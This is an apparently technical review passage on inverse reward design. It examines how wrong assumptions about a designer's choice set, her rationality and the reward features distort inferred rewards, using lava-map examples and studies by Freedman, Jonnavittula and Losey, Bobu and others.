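On the map with the flag, suppose that the designer doesn't mind lava (w = 0). The direct route is then best for her, so she writes the silent proxy whether her alternative is the flag bonus or the lava penalty. If her alternative was the flag bonus and the system knows it, the agent takes the detour, for a true reward of −1.5. If the system assumes it was the lava penalty, the agent takes the route past the flag, for −1.25. Assuming the wrong set therefore gives a regret of −0.25, and the opposite mistake gives +0.25. These average to zero, although neither agent takes the direct route, which would have earned −1.

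The proof doesn't use Bayes' rule. It would hold for any fixed rule, even a bad one, that turned a choice set and a choice into behaviour, so it is not evidence that reward inference works well with a wrong set. The matching figures for A1 and A2 in the experiment also add little support, because the A2 cases are presumably the A1 cases with the two sets swapped. Independent random draws would be very unlikely to produce exactly opposite results.

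The theorem assumes that the person makes the same choice from either set, which excludes the most harmful errors. If the same option is best in each of two sets, it is also best in the two combined, so the theorem covers only the classes where the best option overall is in both sets. A designer who dislikes lava would write the penalising proxy if she had a lava sensor and the silent proxy if she didn't. If she has the sensor and the system assumes she doesn't, she writes a proxy that the system's model rules out, which reveals the mistake. This error therefore doesn't offset the harm from wrongly assuming that she has a sensor.

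The premise that opposite errors are equally likely is also doubtful for written rewards. A system that sums over all possible weights assumes that the designer considered all of them, but participants in the study by Booth and colleagues tried 4.1 rewards on average, so such a system will usually assume too large a set. Even if errors balanced across many systems, a system that always made the same error would not benefit from the opposite errors of others.

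An agent that plans with the average reward does best, in expectation, with the correct choice set, provided that the designer's true reward comes from the assumed prior and she chooses with the assumed β. The small average benefit in A2 is therefore not a reason to prefer a false set. A2 looks favourable because it includes only designers whose best option was available to them. Those whose best option was unavailable belong to B2, and a system that assumes too large a set will have designers of both kinds.

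### What is known about written rewards

Freedman and colleagues left other kinds of feedback to future work, and no later study appears to have tested the effect of assuming a wrong choice set when the feedback is a written reward function. The user studies by Ratner and colleagues and by He and Dragan varied how designers encountered the environments but did not vary which proxies they could write.

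Researchers have discussed this problem for other kinds of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of a talk Freedman gave at Stanford, lists wrong assumptions about the choice set among the problems of learning from human feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the framework of Jeon and colleagues to model demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

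The five classes and the argument about the worst option also apply to written rewards, because they depend only on the two sets and the likelihood. The size of the losses may differ, however. Mindermann and colleagues point out that many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so discarding many proxies still leaves most behaviours available. For example, a designer without a lava sensor might do just as well with a temperature sensor.

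Some methods record which reward functions the designer chose from, so they don't have to guess. In active inverse reward design, the likelihood sums over only the small set of rewards that the system shows the designer. Mindermann and colleagues found in simulations that, after as few as five questions, small, randomly chosen sets led to lower regret in new environments than the full set of 10,000 rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the same kind of question. However, Mindermann and colleagues' simulated designers considered every option they were offered, and a real designer who sees ten reward functions may examine only three.

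Automated reward design can also record the alternatives. In Eureka, one of the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a language model writes eight rewards per round, and the system trains an agent on each and keeps the reward whose agent scores highest on a benchmark. In one round on a button-pressing task, the agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The log contains the exact choice set, but an inference from Eureka's choices would recover what the benchmark measures, which may differ from what a person wants. In simulated humanoid tasks, nine of the 67 policies learned with such methods earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

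## Whether to assume many alternatives or few

A system with no record of the designer's alternatives has to guess what they were, and it may include options she didn't have or miss some that she did. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set, while Jonnavittula and Losey, in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for a small one. Both groups studied demonstrations, so applying either recommendation to written rewards is an extrapolation.

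The default is to assume many alternatives. Jeon and colleagues define the choice set for demonstrations as every possible trajectory. The equivalent for written rewards is every possible combination of weights.

### The argument for a large set

In the experiments by Freedman and colleagues, the largest losses occurred when the assumed set included an option better than any the person had and also lacked some of her real options. A larger assumed set includes more of her real options, which makes this combination rarer. They therefore tentatively advise assuming many alternatives, but leave testing this advice to future work.

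For example, on the map with the flag, adding the flag bonus to an assumed set containing only the silent proxy and a lava penalty reduced the number of lava cells the agent crossed from three to one.

Freedman and colleagues also argue that assuming a set that is merely too large tends to help if the person's best option was available to her. The evidence is weak, because the average benefit in such cases was less than half its standard error. Enlarging the set can also add an option that the person would have preferred but never had.

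### The argument for a small set

Jonnavittula and Losey consider people who teach an assistive robot arm with a joystick, including people with disabilities. Suppose a user wants the arm to carry coffee upright, but the best she can manage is to spill three quarters of it. If the robot assumes she could have spilled any amount from none to all, her demonstration looks worse than most alternatives, so the robot infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

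Their proofs assume that the person always chooses the best option she has, which corresponds to an infinite β. They also assume that the observed choice is always in the assumed set, since the robot can add it, and that no two trajectories earn the same reward. A system overestimates the person if its assumed set contains all her real options and some others, and underestimates her if the set contains only some of her real options and nothing else.

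With these premises, the likelihood of the observed choice is 1 under any reward that makes it the best option in the assumed set, and 0 under every other reward. Adding an option can only change a likelihood from 1 to 0, which happens when the new option beats the observed choice. Overestimating the set therefore leaves at most as many possible rewards as the correct set would, and underestimating it leaves at least as many.

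If the system assumes the person chose from more options than she did, it can at worst become certain of the wrong reward. One of the added options may be better than her choice under her true reward, in which case the true reward gets probability 0. If her choice is the best option under only one other reward, that reward gets probability 1. If the system assumes too few options, at worst it learns nothing. The assumed set may contain only her choice, which is then the best option under every reward, so the posterior equals the prior.

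Under these premises, the best of all the person's real options is also the best of any smaller group that includes it, so the true reward always has likelihood 1 when the system underestimates her set of options. The true reward's posterior probability therefore can't fall below its prior.

The designer without a lava sensor could write only the silent proxy. If the system assumes that she never errs and could also have penalised lava, it gives her true weight of −2 a probability of 0. If it assumes that the silent proxy was her only option, that probability stays at one third.

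Learning nothing from a proxy reward can still lead to harm. If a designer writes a lava penalty and the system assumes the designer could have chosen only that proxy, a planner that maximises average reward walks into the lava. The same happens when the system wrongly assumes that the test map had no lava.

The guarantee also fails if the person makes mistakes. Suppose a designer who hates lava could have written any of the three proxies on the flag map but writes the silent one by mistake. With β = 2 and the correct set, her true weight has a probability of 8.6%. Leaving the flag bonus out of the set lowers this to 2.7% and makes +2 the most probable weight, because the system no longer has evidence that she turned down the route with the most lava.

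### Building a small set from what the person did

The system still needs some way to find options that the person really had. Jonnavittula and Losey show that waiting for her to demonstrate them all is impractical. If she has n options, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that N demonstrations include a given option with the lowest reward is at most

1 − [(n − 2 + e^β) / (n − 1 + e^β)]^N.

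With two options and β = 5, that is at most 29% after 50 demonstrations. People trying to teach a task well rarely show the worst they can do. A reward designer's drafts may reveal more, because designers working by trial and error often write bad rewards before good ones.

The algorithm instead generates alternatives from each demonstration. Some are noisy copies, as if the user's hand had slipped. Others follow a similar path with fewer joystick commands, or with commands that change less often. A user who managed the original could probably have produced these too. In the coffee example, the easier versions spill more, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

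They tested this with simulated people in four environments, each with a short list of possible rewards:

- In Lavaworld, the person steers a point towards a goal and can see lava only when it is nearby.
- In Cartpole, she balances a pole but can change her input only at intervals.
- In Lander, she lands a spacecraft with the same restriction on her inputs.
- In Swarm, she guides three race cars through obstacles but can control only one at a time.

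The simulated people ranged from unreliable to highly reliable. Across the environments, the algorithm recovered what they wanted from imperfect demonstrations. Compared with a system that had the correct choice set, a standard method that assumed the people could have given any demonstration was more confident, and the methods with small choice sets were less confident.

Ten students at Virginia Tech used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. They had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the arm's hand, stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's movements, and carry coffee although moving the arm sideways tilted the cup. The standard method reproduced the participants' flawed demonstrations. Comparing the demonstrations only with noisy copies was not enough to reveal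 what the participants meant. The full algorithm came closer to the true weights and produced nearly optimal movements, and participants rated it significantly higher than the other two methods (p < 0.01).

This study is small, and its design favours small sets because the researchers chose controls that prevented participants from showing the movement they wanted, so the best option was always missing. The study covers only demonstrations, and it did not test whether a small set discards useful information when people can show exactly what they want. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) applies a similar idea to corrections and preferences as well, by training a reward model to score the person's input above nearby alternatives.

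### Opposite findings about confidence

The two papers also disagree about which error makes a system overconfident. Both measure confidence by entropy, compared with the entropy that the correct choice set would give. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that larger sets make the system overconfident. Freedman and colleagues found the reverse in the cases where both the assumed and correct sets contained the best option. Smaller assumed sets lowered entropy by 0.256 on average, which they read as overconfidence, and larger sets raised it by 0.256. Entropy fell in at least three quarters of the cases with smaller sets, so a few unusual cases can't account for the average.

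The simplest version of the lava example agrees with Jonnavittula and Losey. If the system assumes that the designer could write only the silent proxy, all three lava weights remain equally probable and the entropy is 1.585 bits. If it assumes that the designer could also write the penalising proxy, with β = 2, the probabilities become 2.7%, 41% and 56%, and the entropy falls to about 1.135 bits. But adding the second proxy couldn't have raised the entropy, because equal probabilities already have the highest possible entropy.

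The flag map is a fairer test. Suppose the designer doesn't mind lava and chooses the silent proxy over the flag bonus. The system may correctly assume that these two were her only options, or it may assume that she could also have written a lava penalty, which she couldn't. Both sets include the silent proxy, her best option.

| β | Assumed set | w = −2 | w = 0 (true) | w = +2 | Entropy (bits) |
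|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | 62% | 38% | 0.03% | 0.96 |
| 2 | too large | 8.6% | 91% | 0.1% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | correct | 57% | 34% | 9% | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | too large | 38% | 46% | 16% | 1.47 |

The larger set makes the system more confident at β = 2, as Jonnavittula and Losey would predict, but less confident at β = 0.5, as in the experiments by Freedman and colleagues. The lava penalty is evidence against a weight of −2, and at β = 0.5 this evidence is just strong enough to even out the probabilities.

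A larger set of alternatives can raise or lower confidence when the person can make mistakes, but it can never raise entropy when she can't and all rewards start out equally probable. Freedman and colleagues started from equal probabilities but used a noisy model with a fixed β, whose value they don't report. That could explain their result, but Jonnavittula and Losey also used noisy models in their simulations and found that large sets caused overconfidence.

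Freedman and colleagues published two versions of their paper with the same figures, and neither explains the signs. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* guesses that a system with fewer alternatives becomes surer of the choice it observes. But in the formula, removing an alternative raises the likelihood of the choice under every reward, and most under rewards that favour the removed alternative. This conflict is unresolved, but repeating the experiment with several values of β would show whether the noisy model accounts for it.

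### The same problem in economics

Economists use the same exponential formula to estimate preferences from purchases, often without knowing which products a shopper considered. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) explains that including products that were unavailable to the shopper biases the estimates no matter how much data there is, but leaving out some of the products the shopper considered does not necessarily bias them.

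The size of the error depends on π, the probability that the person would have picked one of her real options if offered the whole assumed set. If the assumed set contains all her real options, dividing the mistaken likelihood by π gives the correct one. For the designer without a lava sensor, π at β = 2 is 0.047 if her lava weight is −2, 0.731 if it is 0 and 0.993 if it is +2. These are also the mistaken likelihoods of the silent proxy, so the corrected likelihood is 1 for every weight and the posterior equals the prior. The correction is largest at −2, the weight under which she would most have wanted the missing option.

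Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made 10 choices from up to five products. The true preference coefficient was 2. When 10% of the people could not choose one randomly selected product, but the model treated all five as available to everyone, the estimate was 0.22 too low. When the missing product was their favourite, the estimate was 0.35 to 0.74 too low, depending on how much better the favourite was than the next best.

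This supports Jonnavittula and Losey's warning about large sets, but small sets also have to meet a condition. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, acknowledge that their original rule for building small sets from a person's own choices was too loose. The rule has to be symmetric, meaning it would have produced the same set if the person had chosen any other member of it. Although they don't dismiss the problem, their simulations suggest that breaking this condition often does little harm.

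Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm doesn't appear to meet this condition. It compares a demonstration with simpler alternatives, so if the person had given one of those instead, the algorithm would have compared it with even simpler ones.

### Applying the advice to written rewards

Much of the disagreement disappears when we consider which options the system adds or leaves out. Adding the flag bonus helped because the designer could have written it, but adding a lava penalty misled the system when she couldn't write one. A small set is safe in Jonnavittula and Losey's sense only if every option in it was available to her. Although the set containing the silent proxy and the lava penalty has only two members, it led to the worst result on the flag map.

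The papers also use different measures of success. Freedman and colleagues base their advice mainly on average regret, which an overly small set of options can raise by discarding evidence. Jonnavittula and Losey want to avoid the worst inference. We can compare the losses from the two errors on the original lava map, with β = 2 and a cautious planner that draws 20 samples. Assuming too many options leads to an average loss of 0.87 if the designer hates lava and has no sensor. Assuming only the silent proxy leads to a loss of 0.29 if she has a sensor and doesn't mind lava. If every designer who writes the silent proxy is one of these two kinds, the small set is better on average when more than a quarter of them lack the sensor.

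A system that sums over all possible weights usually overestimates how many options a designer working by trial and error had. Knox and colleagues suspect, based on informal conversations with researchers, that designing by trial and error is common well beyond driving. There are exceptions, such as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), in which 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions to satisfy another person's preferences, so a system could record exactly which options they had.

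Whether the designer's best option is missing probably depends on the feature. This is an inference from how people write rewards, which neither paper tested. If a designer has included a grass penalty, she can type any number for it, and many numbers produce the same behaviour, so something close to her best option was probably available. It then seems reasonable to assume a fairly large set of grass weights. If her reward doesn't mention lava, she may have had no sensor for it or never thought of it, so the system shouldn't readily assume that she rejected a lava penalty.

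One way to apply Jonnavittula and Losey's idea would be to compare each reward only with versions that leave out one of its terms. A lava penalty would then count as evidence that the designer dislikes lava, and at β = 2 it would raise the probability of −2 to 78%. A reward with no lava term would leave the prior unchanged.

This rule is biased because it is not symmetric. Suppose all designers can write either proxy, and lava weights of −2, 0 and +2 are equally common among them. The system would give −2 an average probability of 51%, although only a third of the designers have that weight. The bias leads to unnecessary detours around lava, but with bonuses it would make the system overestimate how much designers want whatever they reward, which is dangerous when a designer added the bonus only to help a slow learner.

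## Assuming the reward is built from the right features

Inverse reward design can handle a designer's reward that omits lava, as long as the rewards the system considers include a weight for lava. An untested lava weight stays uncertain, so a cautious planner avoids lava. If none of those rewards includes a lava weight, the system cannot represent its uncertainty about lava, and the planner's caution does not extend to it.

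Suppose the designer tested on a map without lava and wrote the silent proxy. The system correctly models which map she used, but the only feature in its hypotheses is the number of steps, at −0.25 each. Every hypothesis gives the direct route −1 and the detour −1.5, so the direct route also has the better worst case, and even a cautious planner takes it, crosses the lava and earns −3.

More evidence can't correct this, because if the true reward has zero prior probability, its probability stays zero after every update. New proxies only shift probability among wrong rewards.

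A system can exclude the true reward even when it has the right feature. Shi and Knox's procedure searches only weights between 0 and 1 by default, on the assumption that more of every feature is better. A feature that counts lava cells breaks this assumption, because its true weight is negative. For such cases, Shi and Knox recommend a range from −1 to 1.

### Terrain as colours and as classifier outputs

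Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is a version of Lavaland that describes each cell by its red, green and blue values.

The colours on their maps show why this fails. Lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. If a cell's reward is a weighted sum of its colour values, the target must be worth as much as lava and grass together. A designer who dislikes both lava and grass would therefore have to dislike the target even more. If instead the target is worth +1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2, which makes it better than the target. This can happen even if the training map has no lava, because the values of the target and grass determine the value of lava.

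The harder Lavaland variant also has no feature that marks lava, but it describes each cell by 50 numbers. The terrain type determines the average and spread of these numbers. The researchers wanted a proxy that gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and they turned it into a reward in two ways. In the first, they sampled 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains and fit a linear reward directly to the raw numbers. In the second, they trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and attached the three values to its labels.

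With the raw numbers, the inferring agent avoided lava about as well as it had in the simpler versions. This is plausible because the reward has 50 weights, and the training map fixes at most the values of the three familiar terrains. Unless the typical lava cell is a weighted combination of the other three, some linear rewards that fit the training map give lava a very low value and others give it a high one. The hypothesis space therefore includes rewards close to the true one, and the cautious planner takes them into account.

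With the classifier, both the literal agent and the inferring agents did worse. The classifier has no label for lava, so it assigns each lava cell to one of the familiar types, and on most maps it has a fair chance of labelling at least one of them as target. The literal agent then heads for that cell. Inference is also harder because the proxy's behaviour depends on labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers. The system has to find linear rewards that reproduce this behaviour, which is much easier with the raw proxy, and also work out how much those rewards can differ on lava.

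Inferring the reward from the labels alone would be even worse. Under every hypothesis, a lava cell labelled as target would then have the same reward as the target, so the agent would not avoid it, however cautious it was.

### A hidden feature that accompanies a visible one

A missing feature can also distort the weights of the features that the system does have. Suppose the designer's true reward is −0.2 for each grass cell and −2 for each sprinkler the robot runs into, but the system has no feature for sprinklers. On the training maps, every route crosses ρ sprinklers for each grass cell. If g is the number of grass cells on a route, the true reward from grass and sprinklers is

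−0.2g − 2(ρg) = (−0.2 − 2ρ)g.

With ρ = 0.5, this is −1.2g. In general, the system learns the visible weight plus ρ times the hidden weight. The designer is exactly as likely to choose any given proxy as someone who gives grass a weight of −1.2 and doesn't care about sprinklers, so no evidence from these maps could distinguish the two. More proxies make the system more certain of −1.2, and so does a higher β.

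A weight of −1.2 is right for the training maps but becomes wrong when the ratio changes. The table shows what an agent with this weight does after deployment if each extra step still reduces the reward by 0.25.

| What the agent meets | True cost | Learned cost | What it does | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass cell without a sprinkler | 0.2 | 1.2 | walks 4 extra steps to avoid it | 0.8 |
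| Grass cell with a sprinkler | 2.2 | 1.2 | crosses it to save 6 steps | 0.7 |
| Dirt cell with a sprinkler | 2 | 0 | crosses it to save 2 steps | 1.5 |

The last row is the most dangerous because the learned reward gives the agent no reason to avoid sprinklers on dirt, however many there are.

The visible weight can even have the wrong sign. If the designer valued grass at +0.2 per cell, the system would learn a weight of −0.8 and infer that she disliked it.

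Adding a sprinkler feature to the hypotheses would make the system appropriately uncertain about the weights, though it would not reveal the true ones. From the training maps, the system could infer only that the grass weight plus half the sprinkler weight is −1.2. Weights of −0.2 for grass and −2 for sprinklers fit this, but so do −1.2 and 0. A cautious planner would then avoid sprinklers on dirt as well. The two conflicting sensors in Lavaland posed the same problem, and the inferring agent could handle it because both sensors were among its features.

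### Trusting people less when no hypothesis explains them

The sprinkler example is hard to detect because the ratio is constant. If sprinklers were scattered independently of the grass, no grass weight would explain the designer's choices well, and they would look erratic. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this kind of poor fit as a warning sign. Their system infers β together with the weights. If some set of weights explains what a person did, the inferred β is high. If none does, probability moves to low values of β, where the person's behaviour is weak evidence about the weights, and the posterior over rewards stays close to the prior. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 because otherwise larger weights could compensate for a smaller β.

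They tested this with demonstrations rather than written rewards. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The system used three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. It compared 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the system inferred the correct weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the system spread probability almost evenly over the weights and concentrated it on the lowest values of β. The system could not learn what people wanted, but it did not infer a different preference from their demonstrations.

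A different starting position produced the failure that the sprinkler derivation predicts. People again kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed clear of the laptop. The system inferred with high confidence from such a path that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations led to a low β. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence but still left the laptop hypothesis somewhat ahead. Varied demonstrations can therefore reveal a correlation between features that a single demonstration can't, if people happen to include some in which the features don't occur together.

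β can also be low when no feature is missing. The system had a feature for distance from the table, and the optimal demonstration moves the cup down to the table at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which the system treated as a mistake. As a result, a single demonstration did not clearly identify the goal, though all 12 together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

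### Learning less from a push

An earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), applied the idea to physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it moves. A push intended to keep the arm away from someone's body may also bring it closer to the table. If the robot has a feature only for the table, it will learn to stay low, which the person did not intend.

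The 2018 method checks how efficient the push was. The robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have produced the same change in the features it has, compares it with the actual push u, and estimates

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, and ‖u‖² measures the effort. With k = 7, if a person spent 10 units of effort and 9 would have been enough, β is 3.5. If 1 unit would have been enough, β is 0.39, and the person probably wanted something other than a change in those features. The robot converts β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it has, and scales the change in its weights by that probability.

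The researchers first collected pushes from 12 people and calculated β with different features removed from the robot's list. β was significantly higher when the list included the feature people were correcting (p = 0.0017). In a second study, 12 participants corrected either the height of a cup or its angle, and the researchers compared a robot using the method with one that learned fully from every push.

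When the feature was missing, the cautious robot ended up closer to the desired trajectory, measured by its feature totals (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference, so the extra caution did not noticeably harm learning. Participants didn't rate the cautious robot better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't supply the missing feature. The method also needs calibration data for which the researchers already know whether the relevant feature is missing. The 2020 paper reports the same study, so the two papers provide one test of the corrections method.

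Applying the method to written rewards raises a further difficulty. A person's demonstration may not be optimal under any reward the system considers, but if a proxy uses the system's own features and the agent plans perfectly, the resulting behaviour is always optimal under at least one of those rewards, the proxy itself. The system can explain the designer's choice by assuming that she meant exactly what she wrote, so β does not fall.

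Several proxies could reveal the problem. In the sprinkler example, a good grass weight is −1.2 on maps with one sprinkler for every two grass cells and −2.2 on maps with a sprinkler in every grass cell. If these weights lead to different routes, no single grass weight explains both proxies well.

### Features that people neglect

A person can also neglect a feature that the system has. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances, although she cares about the laptop too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own β:

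P(τ | w) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

where τ is the demonstrated trajectory. Only the product of β and the weight affects the probability, so the demonstrations look the same whether a person doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) or didn't attend to it (β = 0).

Their method looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, because people who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady. It uses simulated demonstrators, who either pursue or ignore each feature, to determine how much variation is unusual. The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by telling the user that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the two sets of demonstrations, it assigns the named feature a low β in the first set and a high β in the second.

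In simulations with four relevant features, these questions generally recovered the reward faster than questions about randomly chosen features. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after the robot named the feature and fell by 0.018 after it asked for demonstrations without guidance. Both changes are small on this scale, where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories. Much of the difference also came from how the researchers weighted the demonstrations. When they used the same weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

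The participants knew all four goals and got a reminder before each condition, so the study tested divided attention rather than forgetting. The robot always named the right feature, whatever its own analysis would have found. The method takes the list of features as given, so it can ask about a neglected laptop but not about something missing from the list. It also cannot detect neglect of a feature that never varies, such as lava on a map that has none.

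The same ambiguity arises for written rewards when a proxy gives a feature zero weight. A single proxy provides no variation to measure, but the system could still ask the designer about the feature by name.

### Deriving features from stated objectives

Shi and Knox start before anyone has chosen the features. The designer lists everything she wants from the task and keeps asking why each item matters until she reaches objectives she values for their own sake. For example, avoiding traffic and construction both become minimising travel time, and avoiding tolls becomes minimising cost. She then finds something measurable for each objective, such as peak acceleration for collisions or a satisfaction score for passenger discomfort.

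Asking why an objective matters could help with hazards the designer never thought of. If she wants the robot to avoid puddles and asks why, she may realise that she wants to avoid damage. A feature that measures expected damage would cover lava as well as puddles. But the robot would need to predict damage from lava before touching it. The procedure also assumes that every objective has measurable stand-ins. If an objective has none, the advice is to break it down into more concrete objectives or redefine it.

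The next step removes redundant features. The designer draws a graph of which measurements cause which others, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers the ones she needs. It counts a measurement as covered if the set contains it or covers all its direct causes. This can recreate the sprinkler problem. Suppose she replaces passenger discomfort with acceleration, its only cause in her graph, but cabin heat also causes discomfort. If the hot trips in her tests were also the jerky ones, the weight on acceleration will include some of her dislike of heat. That weight will then be wrong for a smooth trip in a hot car.

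The last step finds the weights by asking the designer to choose between pairs of imaginary trajectories. Each question roughly halves the set of weights that fit her earlier answers. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that her answers can never conflict, but this also means the procedure never produces the kind of misfit that Bobu and colleagues use to detect a missing feature. The imaginary trajectories differ only in the listed features, and some set of weights fits whichever answer she gives. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so whether designers who follow these steps leave out fewer features remains untested.

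### The cost of a very large feature set

The obvious remedy is to give the system every feature that might matter. Including an irrelevant feature does not exclude the true reward, which gives that feature a weight of zero. But extra features add uncertainty, which leads a cautious planner to take more detours.

Suppose the direct route on the lava map crosses a painted tile instead of lava. The designer doesn't care about paint, but none of her test maps had any, so the system assigns equal probability to paint weights of −2, 0 and +2. Because the weight could be −2, the cautious planner takes the detour and loses 0.5. It would walk at most eight extra steps to avoid the tile, so the prior limits the loss from each painted tile to 2. The prior doesn't limit the loss from a missing feature. If lava destroys a robot worth 1,000 units of reward, a system without a lava feature will still cross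 lava to save two steps.

On this comparison, a missing feature is worse than a superfluous one, but the small losses from superfluous features add up when there are many of them. If every route crosses several unfamiliar but harmless surfaces, a planner that measures rewards against the starting state may not move at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe staying in place under high uncertainty as desirable, but a robot that does so on most maps is of little use.

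A longer list also makes approximate planning less reliable. With five unfamiliar surfaces and the same prior for each, a set of 20 samples has only an 8% chance of containing one that gives all five a weight of −2. A planner that uses one worst sample for the whole route will therefore often underestimate the risk of a route that crosses all five. Taking a new worst case at each step avoids this but leads to more detours.

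A planner that maximises the average reward avoids these detours, but the longer list gives it no protection from untested hazards either.

A superfluous feature can distort the inferred weights. Suppose the system in the sprinkler example has both features, but the designer cares only about grass, at −1.2 per cell. From the maps, the system can still learn only that the grass weight plus half the sprinkler weight is −1.2. If both weights have the same bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the average estimates are −0.96 for grass and −0.48 for sprinklers. The system has attributed part of the designer's dislike of grass to sprinklers, and only maps with a different ratio of sprinklers to grass could correct this.

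Bobu and colleagues add that a richer hypothesis space makes a missing feature harder to notice, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single action a person takes. Detecting the problem then requires more data, and more varied data. Merker and colleagues' method compares every possible set of neglected features, so computation also grows quickly, from 16 sets for four features to over a million for 20. They also warn that asking people about many irrelevant features wastes their attention and leads to worse answers.

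To shorten the list, they ask a language model whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. In their simulations, this step removed distractors such as distance to a fork. But they instruct the model to reject a feature if its relevance is unclear, and the robot never asks about a rejected feature, so rejecting a relevant one brings back the problem that the long list was meant to solve.

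Keeping doubtful features at a low probability would be safer than removing them, because the system could still learn that they matter. Suppose a system gives a lava weight of −2 a prior probability of 1% and a weight of 0 the other 99%. If the designer then penalises lava on four lava maps, the probability of −2 rises to 61% at β = 2. Until that evidence arrives, a planner that draws 20 samples will include the −2 only 18% of the time, so the low prior gives little protection the first time the system encounters lava.

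## Why some wrong assumptions do more harm than others

A cautious planner with too many features loses a little reward on needless detours, but one without a lava feature can get the robot destroyed. Each of the other assumptions can also be wrong in a mild way or a dangerous way. General results about inference with false models explain much of the difference, but most of them concern observed behaviour, so applying them to written rewards takes some care.

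### Why more data may not help

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, studied what happens to a posterior when no hypothesis predicts the data correctly. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the real frequencies, among those the prior allows. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

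D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is how often observation x really occurs and q(x) is how often the hypothesis predicts it. If the two agree everywhere, D is zero. Otherwise D is the average amount by which each new observation counts against the hypothesis, compared with one that predicted the real frequencies.

Suppose a designer with a lava weight of −2 writes rewards for many copies of the lava map and forgets lava on half of them. The system assumes β = 2, which gives the silent proxy a probability of 4.7% when w = −2, so D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.047) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.953) = 0.86.

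| Lava weight w | Predicted share of silent proxies | Divergence from the real share (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (true) | 4.7% | 0.86 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.12 |
| +2 | 99.3% | 1.81 |

The closest hypothesis is that she doesn't mind lava, which corresponds to a weight of 0. After ten proxies, five of each kind, the odds are about 1,560 to 1 in favour of 0 over the true weight. After twenty, they are more than two million to 1.

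Whether more proxies help depends on how often the designer forgets lava. If she forgets it on fewer than 32% of the maps, the true value, −2, is the closest hypothesis, and more proxies lead the system to it. Between 32% and 92%, they lead it to 0, and above 92%, to +2. The system ends up nearly certain in all three cases, so its confidence doesn't indicate which case it is in.

Adding hypotheses would not necessarily reveal the problem. If the system also considered a weight of −0.5, that hypothesis would predict that exactly half the proxies are silent, with a divergence of zero. The system would then predict her choices perfectly and still be wrong about her reward. An agent with this weight would cross a lava cell to save three steps, although she would rather it walked up to eight extra steps to avoid one.

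With a correct model and plenty of data, the spread of the posterior indicates how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. The review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that this no longer holds when the model is wrong. Convergence to the closest hypothesis also requires certain conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough. With three hypotheses and independent proxies, as here, the law of large numbers is sufficient. For continuous weights, *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves general versions of the theorem for priors and likelihoods whose logarithms are concave. The inverse reward design likelihood has this property whenever the true reward is a weighted sum of features.

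These theorems describe long series of observations, but a designer may write only one reward. A high β has an effect similar to that of a long series, because under the trajectory shortcut it gives one proxy the same weight as many identical demonstrations.

### Which errors reward inference tolerates

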